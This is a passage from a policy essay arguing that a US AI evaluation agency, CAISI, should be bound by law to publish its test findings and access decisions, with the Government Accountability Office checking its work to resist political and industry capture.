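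A duty to publish is probably the best single protection, because it works against both political and industry capture and doesn't depend on who can fire the director. The law could give CAISI 60 days after each evaluation to publish its findings. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would have to say that they had, and congressional committees with security clearances would get the full report. If the White House or a developer asked for a change, CAISI would publish the request and its answer.

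The duty should also cover decisions based on the tests. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gave the administration 30 days to describe its process and standards for limiting access to models, in an unclassified reply with a secret annex if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access under the June executive order. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose a company for its security or its connections.

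Developers may share less with an agency that must publish its findings, which matters a great deal while access is voluntary. An administration could also ignore the publication deadline, and a court might take months to enforce it.

Congress could guard against that by having the Government Accountability Office, which is part of the legislative branch, check the testers. Only Congress can remove the office's head, who serves a single 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the office couldn't block a model or fine a developer. But it could employ a few AI specialists, read CAISI's unpublished results and tell Congress when a finding had disappeared.
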